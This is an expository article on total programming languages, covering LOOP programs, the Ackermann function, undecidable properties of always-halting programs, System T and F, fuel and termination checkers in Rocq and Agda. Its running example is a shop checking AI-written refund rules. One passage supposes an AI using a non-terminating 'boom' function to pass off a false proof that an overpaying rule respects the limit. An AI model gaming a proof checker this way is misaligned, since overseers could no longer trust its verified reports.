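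Every row after the first is one of Meyer and Ritchie's functions, shifted: A(n + 1, y) = fₙ(y + 3) − 3. This is why no LOOP program computes A. Suppose one did, with k instructions and loops nested n deep, where n is at least 1. Each step raises the largest number in the registers by at most one, so the result cannot exceed the largest input plus the running time. In row n + 2, once y is the larger input, this keeps the result below k + 1 applications of fₙ to y. But the entries in that row are fₙ₊₁(y + 3) − 3, and the number of times fₙ₊₁ applies fₙ grows with y, so they eventually exceed this bound. The program therefore fails in row n + 2, and nesting its loops one level deeper only moves the failure to the next row.

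Each row of the Ackermann function's table has a LOOP program that computes it, but no single LOOP program computes the whole table. A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits, so a software team loses nothing by using a language that cannot compute the full function.

### Searches, interpreters and servers

Programmers notice the lost expressiveness in ordinary tasks that are naturally written as a loop that runs until something happens. Many of these tasks can be written in LOOP, but the programmer has to supply a limit on the number of passes.

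Finding the next prime after n is one such task. The obvious program tests n + 1, n + 2 and so on until it finds a prime. Zimmermann turns this into a bounded search with a theorem of Euclid's, which guarantees a prime no later than n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. LOOP has no instruction for leaving a loop early, so a search starting from 101 would make about 10¹⁶⁰ passes, although the next prime is 103. A sharper theorem, that there is always a prime between n and 2n, reduces this to 101 passes. A language with bounded loops and an early exit could stop the search at 103 even with Euclid's limit.

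This method is very general. Matos (2016) notes in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that if a primitive recursive function limits the running time of a program in any language, then the function the program computes is also primitive recursive. The LOOP version computes the limit and then simulates one step of the original program per pass. No program for the Ackermann function has such a limit, so the method can't work for it, however much the author knows. Almost every practical program has a suitable limit, but finding and justifying it is difficult.

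For some loops, nobody knows a limit on the number of steps. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 5, this gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős's remark that "mathematics may not be ready for such problems". ProofAtlas, a site for mathematics by AI agents, lists the conjecture as open, alongside a proof from September 2026 that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. A LOOP program with that limit would be right about those numbers, but it would stop after 34 steps when started from 27, which needs 111. With a higher limit, a failure to reach 1 could still mean either that the limit was too low or that the conjecture is false.

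An interpreter for a general-purpose language has the same difficulty, because some of the programs it receives never finish. Zimmermann shows that carrying out one step of an arbitrary program is primitive recursive, and that only finding the number of steps requires an unbounded search. LOOP therefore cannot express the line `run(p, x)` from the proof of Rice's theorem, but it can express `run(p, x, t)`, which stops after at most t steps. Programmers call an argument like t *fuel*. Adding one unbounded search to LOOP would be enough to express every computable function. Stephen Kleene proved, in a theorem that Matos uses, that any computable function can be computed by searching for the first number that meets a primitive recursive condition and then applying a primitive recursive function to that number.

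LOOP cannot express its own interpreter, even though every LOOP program halts. The interpreter would have some fixed loop-nesting depth n, but it would have to reproduce the results of programs of depth n + 1, and some of those results grow faster than any program of depth n can match.

A server, by contrast, should keep answering requests for as long as the machine is on, so any fixed limit on the number of passes through its loop would be wrong. Usually, a host program in a general-purpose language runs the endless loop and calls the restricted program once per request, as the shop would call its refund rule once per order. Languages such as eBPF and Starlark rely on a host in this way.

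### Short programs that run for aeons

The guarantee that a program is primitive recursive says almost nothing about speed. This one has 12 lines:

```
Y = 0
Y = Y + 1
LOOP X
    Z = 0
    Z = Z + 1
    LOOP Y
        LOOP Z
            Z = Z + 1
        END
    END
    Y = Z
END
```

The innermost loop doubles Z. The loop around it does this Y times, which gives 2^Y, and the outer loop then assigns that number to Y. For X = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the results are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The last of these takes fewer than 66,000 steps, so tests on inputs up to 4 would reveal nothing wrong. For X = 5, the result is 2^65,536. At a billion steps per second, the program would need a 19,712-digit number of years to compute it.

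Meyer and Ritchie acknowledged that a program whose running time has no bound smaller than f₇ "might just as well contain an infinite loop", since on inputs above 2 it would outlast the Milky Way. They added that one could object in the same way to a bound of x⁷, or even of 10,000,000 times x.

So a shop that accepts only LOOP programs still needs a time limit, as it would with Python. It could instead accept only programs of depth one, whose running time is at most 2ᵏ·x, but these cannot multiply a price by a quantity when both come from the order.

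## Why guaranteed halting leaves other properties undecidable

Every LOOP program halts, so a shop that accepts only refund rules written in LOOP can be sure that each rule will finish. But no algorithm can determine, for every such rule, whether it ever produces a refund above the shop's $500 limit.

### The halting problem inside a halting program

Take any program M in a general-purpose language, with its input already built in, and number the orders 0, 1, 2 and so on. Now write this refund rule:

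```
def refund(n):
    if M halts within n steps:
        return 501
    else:
        return 0
```

LOOP can express this rule because n caps the number of steps. If M never halts, the rule pays 0 on every order. If M halts after 8,000 steps, the rule pays 0 on orders up to 7,999 and 501 on every later one. The rule therefore stays within the limit exactly when M never halts, so a checker that could decide whether any given LOOP rule stays within the limit would solve the halting problem.

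Every LOOP program halts, but there are infinitely many possible orders to run it on. A search that would be a single infinite run in Python becomes a series of finite runs, one per order. Suppose M searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts only if it finds one. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and therefore that M never halts. A sound checker could not approve the corresponding refund rule without also establishing that M never halts.

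As with Python, an algorithm can confirm that a LOOP rule overpays whenever it does, but no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe rule. Any sound checker for LOOP therefore fails to accept some safe rules.

### One order and every order

LOOP does make questions about a single order decidable. The checker can determine whether a rule pays more than 500 on order 17 by running the rule on that order. In a Turing-complete language, this question is only semi-decidable because the run may never end.

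Claims about every order are harder to check, but guaranteed halting helps with some of them too. One such claim is that a rule pays 0 on every order. If this is false for a LOOP rule, trying the orders one after another will eventually find a counterexample. For an arbitrary program, the claim means that the program eventually finishes and pays 0 on every order. A run that is still going after a billion steps neither supports nor refutes this. No algorithm can confirm the claim whenever it is true, and none can refute it whenever it is false.

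Logicians rank undecidable questions by how many times they alternate between "for every" and "there is". Matos places this claim on the second level for arbitrary programs and on the first for primitive recursive ones. A hypothetical device that could decide whether any program halts would settle the primitive recursive version, because it could determine whether the search for a counterexample halts, but it would not settle the version for arbitrary programs.

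The table gives several of Matos's results in the shop's terms. "Confirmable" means an algorithm can confirm every yes but not every no, "refutable" means an algorithm can confirm every no but not every yes, and "neither" means no algorithm can confirm every yes or every no.

| Question | Arbitrary programs | LOOP programs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule pay 0 on order 0? | confirmable | decidable |
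| Does the rule finish on every order? | neither | decidable (always yes) |
| Does the rule pay 0 on some order? | confirmable | confirmable |
| Does the rule pay 0 on every order? | neither | refutable |
| Do two rules always pay the same? | neither | refutable |
| Does every whole-number amount occur as a payment? | neither | neither |

The last question stays on the second level because no finite number of runs can show that an amount will never occur, or that every one of infinitely many amounts will occur.

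Guaranteed halting does not make the spending limit easier to check either. A rule that runs forever pays nothing, so overpaying was already the only way to break the limit. The shop gains only if it also requires the rule to pay every customer some amount. LOOP guarantees that every customer is paid, so a single payment above 500 is enough to show that the rule fails the stronger requirement, and nothing else can make it fail.

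### What a checker can learn from the program's text

"Pays 0 on order 0" is a decidable semantic property that some LOOP rules have and others lack, so Rice's theorem does not hold for LOOP. The theorem's proof uses a rule that might run forever, which LOOP cannot express.

A checker can decide any property that depends on finitely many payments, even if the number of payments varies from rule to rule. *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Matos, 2015) gives the example of whether the results for inputs 1 to n are all prime, where n is the result for input 0. Matos conjectured that a checker can decide no more properties by reading the program than by just running it.

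Mathieu Hoyrup found a counterexample. The *complexity* of a list of payments is the length, in characters, of the shortest LOOP program that makes those payments on the first orders. A checker can compute it by running every LOOP program in order of length until one reproduces the list. The corresponding length for a general-purpose language is not computable, because some of the shorter candidate programs never finish.

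Reading a rule's text can help a checker test whether, for every n, the rule's first n payments have complexity at most n + 100. If the text is 250 characters long, the complexity can never exceed 250, because the rule itself produces the payments. The condition therefore holds from n = 150 onwards, and the checker only has to test the smaller values. Someone who could run the rule but not read it could never confirm the property. Only finitely many programs are short enough to meet the condition for the next n, so after any list of payments, all but finitely many possible next payments would break it.

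Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, proved that all semi-decidable properties of LOOP rules come from these two ingredients. A property is semi-decidable exactly when an algorithm can list conditions, possibly infinitely many, such that a function has the property if and only if it meets at least one of them. Each condition has two parts:

- The function starts with a given finite list of values.
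- For every n, its first n values have complexity at most h(n), where h is a computable function that never decreases and grows without limit.

A property is decidable when both it and its opposite have this form. The theorem covers any class of total functions whose programs an algorithm can list, such as the functions computable in polynomial time. Hoyrup returned to such classes in *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (2016).

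One step of the proof explains why the only useful information in a rule's text, beyond the payments themselves, is an upper limit on the length of a program that produces them. Suppose an algorithm A confirms some property by reading a rule's text. Someone who can only run the rule, but knows that some program of at most k characters computes it, can confirm the property too. They list all programs of at most k characters, cross out each one that turns out to differ from the rule on some order, and tick each one that A accepts. If the rule has the property, every program on the list is eventually crossed out or ticked, whereas if it lacks the property, the programs that compute the same function as the rule never are.

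That information doesn't help with the spending limit. A short program can pay 0 on the first trillion orders and 501 on all later ones. Any condition of Hoyrup's form that admits "always pay 0" also admits some rule like this one, which starts overpaying only after h(n) has passed the program's length. The same problem affects most requirements a shop would care about, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, because a short program can meet the requirement for longer than anyone could test and then break it.

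### Comparing two programs

Suppose the shop has a working refund rule and asks an AI to rewrite it more clearly. The shop then wants to know whether the old and new rules are *equivalent*, meaning that they pay the same amount on every order. This is undecidable for LOOP, because the rule built from M is equivalent to "always pay 0" exactly when M never halts. A similar question is undecidable for Datalog, a query language whose programs also always finish. Meyer and Ritchie found a related limit on compilers, which is that no algorithm can find every way to give a LOOP program fewer instructions or less deeply nested loops without making it slower.

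Loops nested two deep are enough to make equivalence undecidable. Any program M can run on a counter machine, whose only instructions are to add one to a register, subtract one, or jump elsewhere in the program if a register holds zero. The refund rule can simulate one step of this machine inside `LOOP n`. Subtracting one and testing for zero each take a single loop, and these loops can run one after another, so the nesting is only two deep.

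Tsichritzis (1970) proved in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* that equivalence is decidable at loop depth one but undecidable at depth two. Several other questions divide the same way, and Tsichritzis concluded that there is "a barrier of unsolvability" between the two depths.

Beck (1975), in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz* ("On the decidability of functional equivalence"), extends the algorithm to depth-one programs with an added instruction that subtracts one. Beck translates each program into a formula of Presburger arithmetic, a decidable theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. For example, y = a ∸ b becomes "either a = y + b, or y = 0 and a + z = b for some z". When one calculation uses the result of another, Beck combines their formulas by requiring that some intermediate value satisfy both. Two programs are equivalent if their formulas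 give the same output for every input.

An equivalence checker can also decide whether a rule respects the spending limit. Adding a cap to the end of the rule makes it pay the smaller of its usual amount and 500. The original rule respects the limit exactly when it is equivalent to the capped version. LOOP can express the cap at depth one, so the limit is decidable for all depth-one rules. The check may still be slow, since Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence* that equivalence at depth one is NP-complete.

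These results depend on the language as well as on the functions it can express. Beck describes a language that expresses exactly the primitive recursive functions but has decidable equivalence. It contains only those LOOP programs that compute a different function from every earlier program in a list ordered by length. An algorithm can find them all, because each difference appears after finitely many runs. Every function then has exactly one program, so two programs are equivalent only if they are identical. But no compiler can translate LOOP into this language, because such a compiler would decide equivalence for LOOP. Beck calls such languages somewhat pathological and excludes them.

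### Multiplication

Depth-one LOOP programs cannot multiply two inputs. Beck kept the single level of loops but added an instruction that adds one register to another. Repeating that instruction in a loop multiplies two numbers, which is enough to make equivalence undecidable.

Equivalence is undecidable even for formulas with no loops, if they can use addition, multiplication and cut-off subtraction. Beck's proof relies on a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. No algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Moving the negative terms to the other side puts any such equation in the form p = q, where neither side contains a subtraction. The shop could then receive a rule that pays

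500 + (1 ∸ ((p ∸ q) + (q ∸ p))).

The sum of the two differences is 0 when p equals q and at least 1 otherwise. The rule therefore pays 501 on orders that solve the equation and 500 on all others, so it stays within the limit exactly when the equation has no solution.

Testing can miss an error even when the equation that triggers it is simple. Let p = a² and q = 61b² + 1, where a and b are positive whole numbers from the order. The smallest order that triggers an overpayment has a = 1,766,319,049 and b = 226,153,980.

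This difficulty arises when a formula can both multiply and test whether two products are equal, which cut-off subtraction makes possible. Multiplication alone does not cause it. Beck notes that an algorithm can decide whether two ordinary polynomials are equivalent by comparing their coefficients. No checker is right about every rule in a language that allows unlimited products and comparisons, but some rules with products are still easy to check. For example, a rule that refunds price times quantity, capped at 500, is obviously safe.

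### Limiting the data

A shop that needs multiplication can instead make its question decidable by limiting the data. Matos considers a function f placed between two fixed programs, g, which prepares the input, and h, which processes the result. For the shop, f would be the rule, g would simplify each order before the rule receives it, and h would adjust the payment afterwards. The question "does the final payment ever exceed 500?" is then decidable for all LOOP rules in only two cases.

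In the first case, g produces only finitely many inputs. For example, g might round the price to a whole dollar, reject anything above $10,000 and discard the rest of the order. The checker can then run the rule on all of the roughly 10,000 inputs, although a single LOOP run may take longer than anyone can wait. In the second case, h makes the answer the same for every rule, as a cap of 500 does. Matos also shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a given g and h fall into either case.

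Limiting a rule's memory makes it checkable even when there are infinitely many possible orders. Suppose an order is a list of any length, with items from a fixed catalogue. A rule that reads the items one at a time, and keeps only ten bits of information between them, has at most 1,024 memory states. Starting from the initial state, the checker can try every catalogue item in every state it reaches, until no new states appear. It then computes the payment for each of those states, which covers every possible order. Such a rule cannot add up the prices on an arbitrarily long order, but it can keep a total that stops rising at 500.

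## What total functional languages can and cannot compute

LOOP's registers hold only numbers, and each loop runs a number of times fixed before it starts. Total functional languages also guarantee that every program halts, but they add lists, trees and functions that take other functions as inputs, and they can express the Ackermann function in four lines.

A functional program consists of equations. In Haskell, a widely used functional language, a programmer may write

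loop n = 1 + loop n

The blog post *Total functional programming* uses the definition `loop n = 1 + loop n` to show why the rules of school algebra fail in Haskell. Under those rules, setting n to 0 and subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1. Haskell classifies `loop 0` as an integer, but evaluating it never produces one. Theorists write ⊥ ("bottom") for the missing value, and every Haskell type contains it. Even e − e = 0 is unsafe, because e might be ⊥.

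In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed a style of programming that excludes ⊥, so that a program's equations are true in the ordinary mathematical sense. He first called the style "strong" and later "total", as in *Total Functional Programming* (2004).

Someone checking a refund rule written in this style can use ordinary algebra and induction. To prove that a property holds for every order, they only need to prove it for an order with no items and show that adding one item preserves it. In Haskell, the proof also has to deal with ⊥. The order of evaluation also doesn't affect the result in a total language, so "x and y" has only one meaning. In an ordinary language it can mean four different operations, depending on which of the two inputs may run forever without preventing an answer.

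### Three rules

Turner's first rule is that every built-in operation must give a result, so every case analysis must be complete. If customers can report an item as damaged, late or lost, a refund rule with equations only for "damaged" and "late" is not allowed, because it would crash on "lost". Turner's rule also requires some odd decisions, such as his choice to set 0/0 to 0. The function that returns the first item of a list needs a result for the empty list, but no single value works for lists of every type. The programmer can instead supply a default as an extra input, or have the function return either an item or a marker meaning "none".

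The second rule restricts the definition of new types. A type may refer to itself, as when a list is either empty or an item followed by a list. But it may not refer to itself as the input of a function, as this one does:

```
data Silly = Silly (Silly -> Nat)

selfApply (Silly f) = f (Silly f)
```

A value of type `Silly` is a wrapped function from `Silly` values to whole numbers. Evaluating `selfApply (Silly selfApply)` unwraps the inner `selfApply` and applies it to `Silly selfApply`, which is the original expression again, so the evaluation never ends. The definition of `selfApply` does not mention `selfApply`, so a ban on recursive functions alone would not prevent this. The halting proof uses a similar trick, in which a program receives its own text.

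The third rule allows only *structural recursion*, in which each call receives a part of the data the caller received. This function adds up the prices on an order:

```
total Nil              = 0
total (Cons item rest) = price item + total rest
```

The inner call receives `rest`, which is shorter than the original list, so the calls must end. `loop n` breaks the rule because it calls itself with the same `n`. Turner could have accepted any recursion with a proof that it ends, but he wanted a language for first-year students that keeps programs and proofs separate. A compiler can enforce structural recursion from the program text alone.

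Some familiar algorithms fail this test and need rewriting. Quicksort divides a list into smaller and larger items and sorts each group, but the groups are new lists rather than parts of the original. Treesort puts the items into a tree, then works through its branches, which is structural recursion. Turner notes that every version of quicksort has a matching treesort that makes the same comparisons.

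Fast exponentiation fails because it goes from n to n/2, and the only immediate part of n is n − 1. Turner's remedy is to convert n into a list of binary digits, lowest first, and recurse on the list:

```
pow x Nil        = 1
pow x (On  : ds) = x * pow (x * x) ds
pow x (Off : ds) = pow (x * x) ds
```

To compute 3⁵, the program receives 3 and the binary digits of 5, which are On, Off, On. It multiplies 3 by the result of a recursive call on 9 and the last two digits. That call returns the result for 81 and the last digit, which is 81, so the answer is 3 × 81 = 243. The number of calls grows with the number of digits in the exponent n rather than with n itself.

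Turner estimated, without a formal count, that about 80% of everyday algorithms already obeyed the rule, and conjectured that the rest could be rewritten without becoming slower. Turner also named Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor as an awkward case.

### The Ackermann function in four lines

Structural recursion on numbers looks like primitive recursion, which cannot produce the Ackermann function. But that limit applies only when the recursion produces numbers. In a functional language it can produce functions:

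```
next f 0     = f 1
next f (y+1) = f (next f y)

ack 0     = successor
ack (x+1) = next (ack x)
```

Here `ack x` is a whole row of the Ackermann table. Row 0 is the function that adds one, and `next` turns each row into the one below it by applying that row's function repeatedly. Both `ack` and `next` recurse only on the next smaller number. LOOP cannot build rows this way because a row is a function, and LOOP's registers hold only numbers.

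### Which functions each language defines

Logicians had studied the languages this style is based on long before Turner. The smallest is the *simply typed lambda calculus*, which has only functions, each with a fixed type for its input and output. It represents the number 3 as the function that applies any given function three times. If inputs and outputs must use the same number type, it can define only combinations of addition, multiplication and a test for zero. It therefore can't define the shop's cap, because for positive amounts any such combination is a single polynomial with no minus signs, and no such polynomial rises to 500 and then stays there.

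Kurt Gödel's *System T* adds whole numbers and primitive recursion over them, including recursion that produces functions. It is *strongly normalizing*, which means that evaluating any program ends, whatever order the steps are taken in. A function is *provably total* in a system of axioms if some program computes it and the axioms imply that this program finishes on every input. Harper (2008), in *A Programming Problem*, states Gödel's result that System T defines exactly the functions that are provably total in first-order arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction. The proof shows that one can write an arithmetical proof that each System T program finishes, and that one can extract a System T program from any arithmetical proof that a function is total.

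Goodstein's function is total, but System T cannot define it because it grows faster than any function System T can define. It counts the steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach 0 from a given starting number. The first step writes the number in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 as well, then replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and takes about 3 × 2^402,653,211 steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that first-order arithmetic cannot prove this.

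The logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced *System F*, which lets functions take types as inputs, so that one sorting function can serve lists of every type. He proved that it defines exactly the functions that are provably total in second-order arithmetic, where the axioms cover sets of numbers as well as numbers. These include Goodstein's function. Turner's style defines at least every function that System T does and at most those that System F does. It reaches that upper limit if its rules for polymorphic types are permissive enough.

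The proof assistants Rocq and Lean, programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, use still richer calculi that add *universes*. A universe is a type whose members are types, and each universe contains the one before. Lean can define every function that the standard axioms of set theory prove total.

| Language | Functions on whole numbers | Ackermann | Goodstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply typed lambda calculus | combinations of addition, multiplication and a zero test | no | no |
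| LOOP | primitive recursive | no | no |
| System T | provably total in first-order arithmetic | yes | no |
| System F | provably total in second-order arithmetic | yes | yes |
| Rocq and Lean | everything in System F and more | yes | yes |

### Why every total language leaves something out

No amount of enrichment produces a total language that can compute every total function. Veldhuizen, in *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, gives the usual proof, which is another diagonal argument:

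1. Let L be a total language whose programs an algorithm can list as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, each taking a number and returning a number.
2. Define d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1. To compute d(n), find the nth program in the list, run it on n and add one. The run always finishes because L is total, so d is a total computable function.
3. If some program in L computed d, it would be pₖ for some k. Then pₖ(k) = d(k) = pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

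So d is missing from L. Adding d to the language creates a new language with its own list of programs and therefore its own missing function. The argument applies only if an algorithm can list the language's programs. The Python programs that always finish compute every total computable function, but no algorithm can list exactly those programs, or even a subset of them that computes all the same functions.

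Veldhuizen also proves that moving a program into a total language is at least as hard as proving that it halts. Suppose an AI converts a Python program into System T by steps that provably preserve what it computes. Because every System T program halts, those steps amount to a proof that the Python program halts. So no algorithm can do this for every Python program that always halts. Veldhuizen thinks programmers may still prefer the conversion to writing a proof, because a restricted language turns the proof into a programming puzzle.

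### Can a total language interpret itself?

An interpreter for L takes the number of a program and an input, and returns the program's result. If L could express its own interpreter, it could also express d, which only adds one to the interpreter's result. So L cannot express its own interpreter. Harper gives this argument for System T and adds that System F can express an interpreter for System T. First-order arithmetic can prove that each individual System T program terminates, but proving that all of them do requires a stronger system, such as second-order arithmetic. Harper posed writing the interpreter as a programming problem and warned that it seemed hard, because its termination has to account for every termination proof in first-order arithmetic.

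*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) therefore surprised people by presenting a self-interpreter for F-omega, a strongly normalizing extension of System F. The result is correct, but its interpreter is not the kind that the diagonal argument rules out. It receives a program of type t as data whose own type records t, rather than as a number, and turns that data back into the program. The diagonal argument requires applying a program to its own representation, and the type system rejects that expression.

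Andrej Bauer replied in Mathematics and Computation's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* that nearly any total language with numbers and pairs meets the same definition, including System T. The definition requires that a representation be fully evaluated and that different programs have different representations. Both conditions are met by a pair whose first half is a number encoding the program's text and whose second half is the program's final value. The interpreter only has to return the second half. Bauer called this an abuse of the definition, acknowledged that the F-omega interpreter had a structure his own lacked, and concluded that the field needed a better definition.

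Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, define an interpreter in a way closer to everyday practice. Their interpreter receives any program as a number, which can encode a string of text. It checks the types itself and returns either the encoded final value or an error. Every program's representation has the same type, so the type system no longer blocks the diagonal argument. They show that F-omega cannot express such an interpreter, assuming the language also has an operation that joins the code of a program to the code of its input.

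A shop that receives AI-written rules as text needs an interpreter of Ding and Zhang's kind, so it faces the old limit that a total language cannot express its own interpreter. The loss is small, because the shop can write the interpreter in a stronger language. Turner also points out that a total language can express its own compiler, since a compiler only translates a program and does not have to run it.

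### Fuel

Like LOOP, richer total languages can express an interpreter that stops when its fuel runs out. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown (2024) built one for System T in System T. Given an encoded program and an amount of fuel k, it returns the program's encoded final value if k is large enough. The condensed version is 336 kibibytes, largely because System T has no built-in pairs or trees, so programs have to encode them as functions. Brown also shows that no System T program can compute, for every encoded program, enough fuel to finish it. If one could, combining it with the fuelled interpreter would give an ordinary interpreter for System T in System T, which Bauer had proved impossible.

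The limit applies only to a single program that finds the fuel for all others. For example, in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, Coquand (2026) had the language model Claude write machine-checked proofs about a formal system for primitive recursive functions. The proofs needed a way to run programs inside that system, which cannot express its own interpreter. Without prompting, Claude built a machine that carries out one step at a time. It got stuck proving that, for each function f, the system contains another function that gives enough steps for every input. Coquand suggested an old method of Howard and Gandy's, which builds this second function by following the structure of f, and Claude completed the proof.

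With fuel, programmers can write almost anything in a total language. Here is the greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction, where k is the fuel:

```
gcd 0     m n = 0
gcd (k+1) m 0 = m
gcd (k+1) 0 n = n
gcd (k+1) m n = gcd k (m - n) n,  if m > n
              = gcd k m (n - m),  otherwise
```

Each call that receives k + 1 passes k to the next, so the recursion is structural. Every subtraction lowers m + n by at least one, so starting with k = m + n is always enough. For 6 and 4 the pairs are (6, 4), (2, 4), (2, 2) and (2, 0), and the answer is 2.

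Turner calls this method, already familiar from LOOP, a sledgehammer. System T can express step limits far beyond what any computer could reach, so it can compute every function that anyone could finish computing in practice.

But if the programmer sets the fuel limit too low, the program stops and returns whatever the first equation specifies. When the programmer has reasoned wrongly about a loop, a Python rule may hang, which the shop will notice, whereas a fuelled rule may pay a customer 0 with no sign of an error. Returning a separate "out of fuel" value is safer, because complete case analysis then forces the calling program to handle it. The shop still needs an argument that the fuel suffices if it wants the right amount paid every time.

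### Blum's size theorem

Robert Harper raised a different objection in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), which is that a total language may need an enormously long program to express a function. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967. For any total language L and any computable growth rate h, such as h(k) = 2^(2^k), L can express some function whose shortest program in L is longer than h(k) characters, where k is the length of a program for the same function in a general-purpose language.

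A short proof reuses the diagonal argument. For any number k, let p₀, p₁, … be the finitely many programs in L of at most h(k) characters. Let f(n) = pₙ(n) + 1 if pₙ is on this list, and f(n) = 0 otherwise. Then f differs from every program on the list, so any program for f in L is longer than h(k) characters. L can still express f if it can express finite tables, because f is 0 after finitely many values. A general-purpose language can compute f with an interpreter for L, a formula for h and the digits of k. Only the digits take more space as k grows, and the number of digits grows much more slowly than k, so for large enough k this program has fewer than k characters.

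Harper explains that a program in a total language must contain the proof that it terminates, whereas in a general-purpose language the proof stays outside the program. Some termination proofs are very long, whatever methods the language's designer allowed for. Coquand describes a use for the short programs that general-purpose languages allow. Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem depends on a program that searches through all provable statements until it finds one of a certain form. The argument works only if the program is shorter than a stated threshold, and an open-ended search is short because the program's length does not depend on how long it runs.

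Harper concedes that the theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists. Fuel tells us more about where the bad cases are. Suppose a Python program always finishes within t(n) steps, and System T can express t briefly. A System T program can then simulate the Python program for t(n) steps and return the result. Its length is the combined length of the Python program and t, plus a fixed amount for the simulator. A four-line definition of t, such as the Ackermann function's, covers every run that a physical computer could complete. Blum's enormous increases can therefore affect only functions whose short programs run longer than any limit System T can express briefly. The argument also shows that Harper's explanation is too strong, since a fuelled program contains a large enough number but no proof that it is large enough.

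Much weaker languages do become verbose on ordinary tasks. Veldhuizen's example is a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that accepts strings with an even number of b's and an odd number of a's. A program in a general-purpose language needs two counters and a test to do this, while the regular expression is a dense line of nested brackets that few people could check by eye.

Harper's better argument concerns natural programs rather than short ones. He says that writing the greatest common divisor in System T is painful, and that libraries that hide the difficulty still run a timer that counts down by ones. In the fuelled version above, k is such a timer. A more practical total language could store numbers in binary and allow recursion by halving, as Harper acknowledges, but its designer would still have chosen the permitted forms of recursion in advance.

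His own example also supports the other side. The post gives four equations for the greatest common divisor, covering m > n, m < n and the cases where either number is 0. None covers two equal positive numbers, and repeated subtraction from any two positive numbers eventually reaches such a pair. A language that enforced Turner's rule on complete case analysis would have rejected the equations.

Harper prefers to write the program in a language that allows endless loops and to keep the termination proof separate, as the proof assistant NuPRL does. The proof may still be long, but it doesn't have to be part of the program or slow it down.

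## How Agda, Idris, Rocq and Lean check termination

Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean are proof assistants, Idris is a programming language, and Agda is both. Each can confirm, before a function is run, that it will terminate. No algorithm can confirm this for every terminating function, so these systems look for recursion patterns that always terminate. If a function fits none of the patterns, the programmer has to rewrite it, supply a proof or turn the check off.

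### Why endless recursion proves a falsehood

In all four systems a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. For example, a proof that a refund rule respects the $500 limit is a function that takes any order and returns evidence that its refund is at most $500. The proposition False is a type with no values, so it should have no proof.

Endless recursion would supply one. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give an example in which `boom` takes a number and returns a proof of False:

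```
boom x = boom x
```

The types match, because `boom x` returns the result of another call to `boom`, which has the same type. So `boom 0` would count as a proof of False, even though evaluating it never produces anything. Every proposition follows from False, so an AI could use `boom` to "prove" that a rule paying 600 on every order respects the limit, and the checker would accept the proof.

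### Rocq's guard condition

Rocq's *guard condition* is a more elaborate version of Turner's structural recursion. Each recursive function must have one input that shrinks in every recursive call. When the function splits that input into parts, such as a list into its first item and the rest, the checker marks those parts, and any parts of them, as smaller. Every recursive call must receive a marked value in that input's position. The earlier function for adding up prices passes, but `boom` fails because it calls itself on the original x.

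The usual three-equation definition of the Ackermann function also fails, since neither input shrinks in every recursive call. Rocq does accept the earlier four-line version, which uses only structural recursion.

The real checker is about 1,000 lines of code. It has to handle types that refer to each other and data nested inside other data, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version in 1994, and Tan and Forster describe how others have changed it since. Developers relaxed it in 2012 and tightened it in 2014 because it allowed a proof that contradicted a standard axiom about equivalent propositions. They tightened it again in 2022 and relaxed it in 2024. As a result, the code is the only exact description of what the checker accepts.

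### The size-change test

Agda accepts the three-equation Ackermann function as written. Agda's *Termination Checking* explains that in each recursive call, either the first argument decreases, or it stays the same and the second decreases.

Agda finds such patterns by summarizing each recursive call in a *call matrix*, a table that compares the new call's inputs with the old call's. *The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination* (Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, 2001) represents the same information as a graph. The principle is that a program terminates if every infinite sequence of calls would make some value shrink infinitely often. Whole numbers and finite data structures cannot shrink forever, so no such sequence can occur.

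The Ackermann function makes three recursive calls:

1. A(x + 1, 0) calls A(x, 1).
2. A(x + 1, y + 1) calls A(x, r), where r is the result of call 3.
3. A(x + 1, y + 1) calls A(x + 1, y).

In the matrices, "<" means that the new value is smaller than the old one, "=" that it is no larger, and "?" that the checker knows of no relation. Calls 1 and 2 have the same matrix, P:

| P | new first input | new second input |
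|---|---|---|
| old first input | < | ? |
| old second input | ? | ? |

Call 3 has a different matrix, Q:

| Q | new first input | new second input |
|---|---|---|
| old first input | = | ? |
| old second input | ? | < |

The number r may be enormous, but the checker just records "?" for it.

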